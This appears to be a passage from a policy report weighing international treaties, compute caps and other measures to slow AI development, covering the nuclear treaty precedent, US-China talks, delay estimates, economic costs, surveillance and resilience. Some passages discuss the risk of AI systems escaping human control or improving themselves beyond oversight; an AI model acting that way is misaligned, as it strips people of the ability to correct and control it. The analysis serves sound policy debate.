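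Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons, although Israel does not officially admit it. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one more day's notice was necessary. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

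In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave those countries less reason to build their own weapons. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991.

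Penalties for staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have been less effective. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both tested weapons in 1998, but it lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted help with the war in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined the treaty. North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006 and has kept building weapons. These cases could give some encouragement to governments that hope to get away with building superintelligence.

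The MIRI draft treaty is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect. It would bar every member from building superintelligence, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep the nuclear weapons it forbids to everyone else. Smaller countries might find this easier to accept, even though only the United States and China would have a veto. But those two would find it harder to accept, because they would give up a technology they are close to leading the world in, while the five nuclear powers gave up very little.

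The main difference is how much failure each treaty can tolerate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still useful even though four countries acquired the bomb outside it, partly because the threat of retaliation has so far deterred them from using nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and retaliation would not deter a system that nobody controlled. If they are right about the danger, an AI treaty only as successful as the nuclear one would not be good enough. Their proposed treaty therefore requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside it.

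### Reaching agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not willing to sign their treaty. They think leaders would act if they understood the risk, and MIRI adds that policies often lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it. MIRI's point is true of some policies, but it does not help predict when support will come or whether it will come in time.

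MIRI describes a gradual route to a treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips and research. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other what their most powerful systems could do, and give notice of major training runs. After that they would negotiate limits, jointly test ways to verify them, and turn the result into a treaty that other countries could join.

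Arms control has often developed in roughly this gradual way, and the early steps require little of the countries involved. But the authors also warn that chips are spreading and methods are improving, which makes a limit harder to verify each year. Slow negotiations could therefore produce a treaty that would have worked when the talks began but no longer does. The countries could reduce this risk by starting to register chips at once, since a register would be useful whatever limit they eventually chose.

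### What companies and governments now support

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urges Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories say competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

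Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown and stronger government regulation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). They supported slowing down together, which is different from promising to stop. A company risks little by favouring a slowdown that its government has refused to organise, so these statements are weaker evidence than a binding agreement between the companies would be.

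President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said a company that thought its technology was unsafe could simply stop (凤凰网).

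Whether Kratsios is right depends on how much each extra builder adds to the danger. In the table, a second builder adds no danger, so a company that stops alone only falls behind. But if each builder carried a separate 20 per cent risk, two builders would have a 36 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both would then average about −3, whereas a builder that stopped alone would average −2. A company that believed this would have good reason to stop even if its rival continued. With many rivals, one company's stopping would bring less benefit, which makes the companies' demand for a joint rule more reasonable.

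The US and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit AI. At a September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House text uses Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses only "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the agreement doesn't commit either side to a view on superintelligence in the usual sense. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

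In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

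China's public statements are somewhat warmer. Its government called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), and Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In neither statement did China accept a limit on training or foreign inspectors in its data centres. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage of MIRI's route, but the two governments have not agreed to give notice of training runs, and such notice would be more useful for enforcing a limit.

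Britain is trying to bring in more countries through the Manchester Compact, which it hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
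- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims is a ban or a limit on computing power, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and Britain's AI Security Institute told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If the compact gave outside experts a right to inspect companies, those experts could later help enforce a limit. A general promise of openness would help much less with enforcement. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting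 of the year.

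## Weighing the delay gained against the costs

A cap on training compute slows AI progress but doesn't stop it, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. The size of the slowdown depends on how much of the earlier progress came from larger training runs rather than better methods.

### How much a cap slows progress

Suppose training compute grows by a factor c each year, and better methods make each FLOP a times as useful. The combined gain is a × c a year. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes the two contributions comparable. If a law stops training compute from growing, what remains is

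share of the former growth rate = ln a / (ln a + ln c)

For c = 4.5, a typical estimate from 2024, the share is 42 per cent if methods improve threefold a year and 54 per cent if they improve sixfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six.

| Yearly growth in training compute (c) | Share left if methods improve threefold | Share left if methods improve sixfold |
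|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 56% |
| 5 | 41% | 53% |
| 6 | 38% | 50% |

If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in T years, the same progress under a cap takes T divided by the share. The delay is therefore

delay = T × ln c / ln a

With c = 5, a cap adds about 1.5 years of delay at the threefold rate, or 0.9 years at the sixfold rate, for each year that was left when it began. It delays the danger by roughly two to three years if it begins two years beforehand, but by only three or four months if it begins three months beforehand.

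These figures assume a cap at the size of today's largest training runs. A lower cap gains more time, because better methods first have to make up for the lost computing power. The highest estimate that Our World in Data lists is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. MIRI's limit of 10^24 is 940 times lower, so better methods alone would need about six years at the threefold rate, or four at the sixfold rate, to make a run at the limit as productive as Astra's. Matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would take about four years at the slower rate or two and a half at the faster one. Even a low cap on new training would only hold back new abilities and would leave existing ones in place.

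The formula may overstate how much progress would remain, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A law that restricted experiments as well as large training runs would also slow improvement in methods. Some methods, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale, so part of the measured gain from methods depends on scale and would disappear under a cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters little when companies measure their progress every few months, since compute grows modestly in that time. It could matter more for the threefold estimate, which covers eleven years of enormous growth in compute.

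A cap could also delay progress less than estimated, because AI now speeds up the search for better methods. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the whole speed-up came from methods while training compute still grew fivefold a year, a cap would leave 70 to 76 per cent of the current rate, which is still about one and a half times the historical rate. The assumption is extreme, and the estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, but the calculation shows how a cap could fail even to restore the old pace. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar warning from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder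 of Anthropic, who thinks progress may accelerate even if training runs hardly grow.

Growth in training compute may slow without any law. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year, and calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers would reach that length around 2027. If they did not compensate by using more chips, c would fall from 5 to about 3.6, and a cap would add only 0.7 to 1.2 years of delay for each year remaining.

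### Estimates for particular measures

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. In the announcement, Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

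The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. As Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. A six-week delay may make a company lose its place in the race while barely changing when anyone develops dangerous capabilities.

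Requiring a wait before each new model can be used for AI research has a larger effect, because the wait applies to every model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

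A complete halt gains more time, but only until somebody else catches up. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China that wasn't enforced in other countries would last a couple of years, compared with about six months for a halt by the United States alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to close that gap, because Chinese developers now learn a great deal from American models and methods, and a halt would give them less to copy.

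| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cap capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's compute | About a year |
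| Halt in the United States alone | 6 months to a year |
| Halt in the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years |
| Enforced international agreement | Years, possibly decades |

The first four rows all come from the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent evidence. Its forecasters expect AI to automate AI research soon and then improve very quickly. Someone who expects slower progress has little reason to trust the exact numbers, but the ranking is more reliable because it follows from how much of the research each measure leaves unaffected.

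People also disagree about how much delay would be enough. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, more than the American lead can provide, and therefore wants an international agreement.

### The American lead

A country that slows down alone uses up its lead, which worries people who expect AI to decide military and economic power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

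On those figures, the American company could match its rival's research with two sevenths of the compute it now spends on research. If both companies normally spent two thirds of their compute on capabilities, the American company could cut that share to about 19 per cent without falling behind, so a cap of 15 per cent would be slightly too low.

Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their weights and methods. Without that protection, China could steal them and erase much of the American lead overnight.

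This is a good argument for slowing research but not for halting it completely, since 3.5 times as much compute doesn't help a company that is barred from using it for research. The argument also depends on export controls, because the advantage would shrink during the slowdown if China could buy or rent as many chips as it wanted.

### Benefits forgone

People who would have gained from better AI lose something during any delay, and some may die of diseases that it would have helped to cure. A rough calculation shows how large this cost is beside the risk. About 60 million people die each year, in a world of about 8.2 billion. Suppose better AI would prevent a fraction s of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay then costs 60 × s million lives, and it saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

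60 × s / 8,200 ≈ 0.7% × s

If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.07 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,400. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should accept the delay if it removes even a hundredth of that risk. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while counting relief from poverty and illness would weaken it.

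The calculation does not support a delay that fails to reduce the risk. It also means little to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million. The argument about forgone benefits therefore depends mostly on the size of the risk and what people would do with the time.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks many of her colleagues worry far too much about overregulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that the stakes of restricting AI too much are minuscule compared with those of restricting it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to become permanent, because people would not forget about something so useful. That seems right over a century, but a halt without an agreed test for ending it could easily last decades longer than necessary. If AI really would prevent a tenth of deaths, each unnecessary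 year would lead to millions of avoidable deaths.

### Money already committed

Companies are building data centres because they expect larger models. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year and that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. That many H100s would cost about $47 billion at the 2025 price MIRI gave, although newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Meta's Hyperion site should be more than twice as large as Colossus 2 by January 2028.

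Chips already bought could still run existing models, but a company with nothing new to sell might earn much less from them. Investors paid for many of these chips because they expected better models to attract more customers. This possible loss of income is missing from the usual reply that money already spent cannot be recovered, so only the future use of the chips matters. Some of the losses would fall on lenders, suppliers and pension funds that had no say in the decision to build.

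An early limit would cost less, because less money would be at stake. A government could also reduce the cost by announcing the limit in advance. Large data centres take about two years to build, so two years' notice would let companies finish most of what they had started. But they could use those two years to train the models the law was supposed to prevent.

Investors do not seem to mind a small delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the six-week postponement and the 14-day wait, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). This is weak evidence of how they would react to a ban on the company's next product.

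### The advantage to established firms

A cap on new training, like the one in the MIRI draft, protects companies that have already trained a large model, because a new company could not legally train one as large. A limit on the share of compute that goes to research has the same problem to a lesser degree, since 15 per cent of a large company's chips is far more than 15 per cent of a newcomer's.

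Critics therefore distrust limits that the leading companies help to design. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the industry cannot restrain itself, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank examiners. Karpf replies that bank examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

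Anthropic has at least asked for a rule that might burden it more than its rivals. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than most competitors, so the lower threshold could newly cover more of its models than of theirs. But extra reports are a small burden for a large company, so Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its main business.

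Karpf's objection is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules and to give the rules real penalties. It is a weaker argument against having a limit. A government could reduce the advantage by requiring companies with large models to sell access to everyone on equal terms, or by taxing their extra profits. Either policy would need a regulator to oversee prices as well as safety.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

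Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already ban technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that the proposed treaties would forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence. It adds that a ban would not need to be invasive if it began now, but might need to be if it began in ten years and people could by then do meaningful AI development on a laptop.

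The reply is convincing for large data centres, which most people never enter. It is less convincing for the rest of MIRI's plan, which includes inspecting groups of 17 chips, interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Those powers would affect far fewer people than monitoring every laptop, but a government could misuse them against scientists it disliked.

The form of the law also affects how easily officials can abuse it. A limit in FLOP is a crude measure of danger, but it is the same for every company, so favouritism is fairly easy to spot. The AI Futures Project would ideally prefer a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's work was. It admits that a malicious government could exploit such a limit more easily, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

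Leaving AI unrestricted could concentrate power too. If one company or government built a system that could do almost all human work, including military work, its rivals might be unable to resist it. Someone who mainly fears tyranny has to weigh the inspectors' powers against that possibility, and the balance depends heavily on whether courts can review what the inspectors do.

### The jump when the limit is lifted

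Chips and ideas can accumulate while a limit is in force. If companies kept buying hardware as before during a three-year freeze on training compute, their next models could use 125 times as much compute as the last ones, a factor of five for each year. Much of the extra hardware could come from outside the leading companies, since Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

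Improved methods accumulate only if the law prevents companies from using them. Developers under a compute cap apply each improvement immediately, but a limit on pretraining loss would force them to set many aside. At the threefold annual rate, three years of unused methods would add another factor of 27, and lifting the limit would allow a combined gain of more than 3,000-fold.

Such a jump would bring AI back towards the level it would have reached without the law. The danger is that developers would get there within months, skipping the intermediate models whose failures might have warned people what was coming. Larsen and colleagues reply that the jump makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevented. They also point out that a government could avoid the jump by keeping the limit or raising it gradually. If it let training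 runs grow fivefold a year after the freeze, progress would return to about its old pace and the three-year delay would remain.

Lifting the limit gradually works only while somebody still controls it. If a treaty collapsed, every member would have stored chips and a strong reason to use them before the others did. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements. Limiting chip production would be less drastic, and MIRI's draft allows it, but it would add to the economic losses. The freeze itself would probably reduce the problem somewhat, because companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips.

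### Resilience as an alternative

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow, partly because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. They favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

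Resilience could mean repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or keeping hospitals and power grids running when their computers fail. These defences do not depend on choosing the right threshold. They help against models people have already downloaded, and against hackers and germs that have nothing to do with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile.

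The AI Futures Project disagrees about the basic trend. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become so capable that no argument about what it cannot do will hold. If that happened, a better-defended power grid would offer little protection. Slow institutions are also a problem for the resilience strategy, because organisations that take years to adopt AI may also take years to build defences against it.

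The two approaches are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A delay gives institutions more time to prepare. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right that organisations change slowly, a pause in new models would also cost less at first, since most organisations would still be learning to use the old ones. The approaches conflict mainly over a strict ban, which would be very expensive if superintelligence is not coming but may be indispensable if it is.

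### When the trade is worth making

A limit is most worthwhile if it begins while dangerous AI is still some years away and still needs a large data centre, because the delay is then long and inspectors can leave ordinary computers alone. A law that also slows research into AI methods is better still, provided that this does not require watching large numbers of people. If AI research is already nearly automated, a cap on training compute would gain little time, and governments would also have to restrict the use of AI in research.

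The extra time also has to reduce the risk. It probably will if researchers can use it to study models resembling the dangerous ones, and companies can use it to secure their model weights. It is less likely to help if the hard problems appear only in systems more capable than the limit allows. The AI Futures Project criticises fixed caps on research compute for a related reason, which is that they gain most of their time while AI is still fairly weak. Its forecasters would prefer to have the extra months later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety work. Waiting is risky, however, because a government might recognise that moment too late or lose the will to act.

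The trade looks bad if a country stops alone, uses up its whole lead and then has to race from behind. It also looks bad if the limit is likely to end suddenly with warehouses full of unused chips, or if officials can decide case by case which companies may continue. Someone who thinks AI will remain under human control without special effort would see even a well-designed ban as giving up medicines and income for almost no benefit, though a reporting rule or some spending on resilience could still be worthwhile because they would sacrifice much less.
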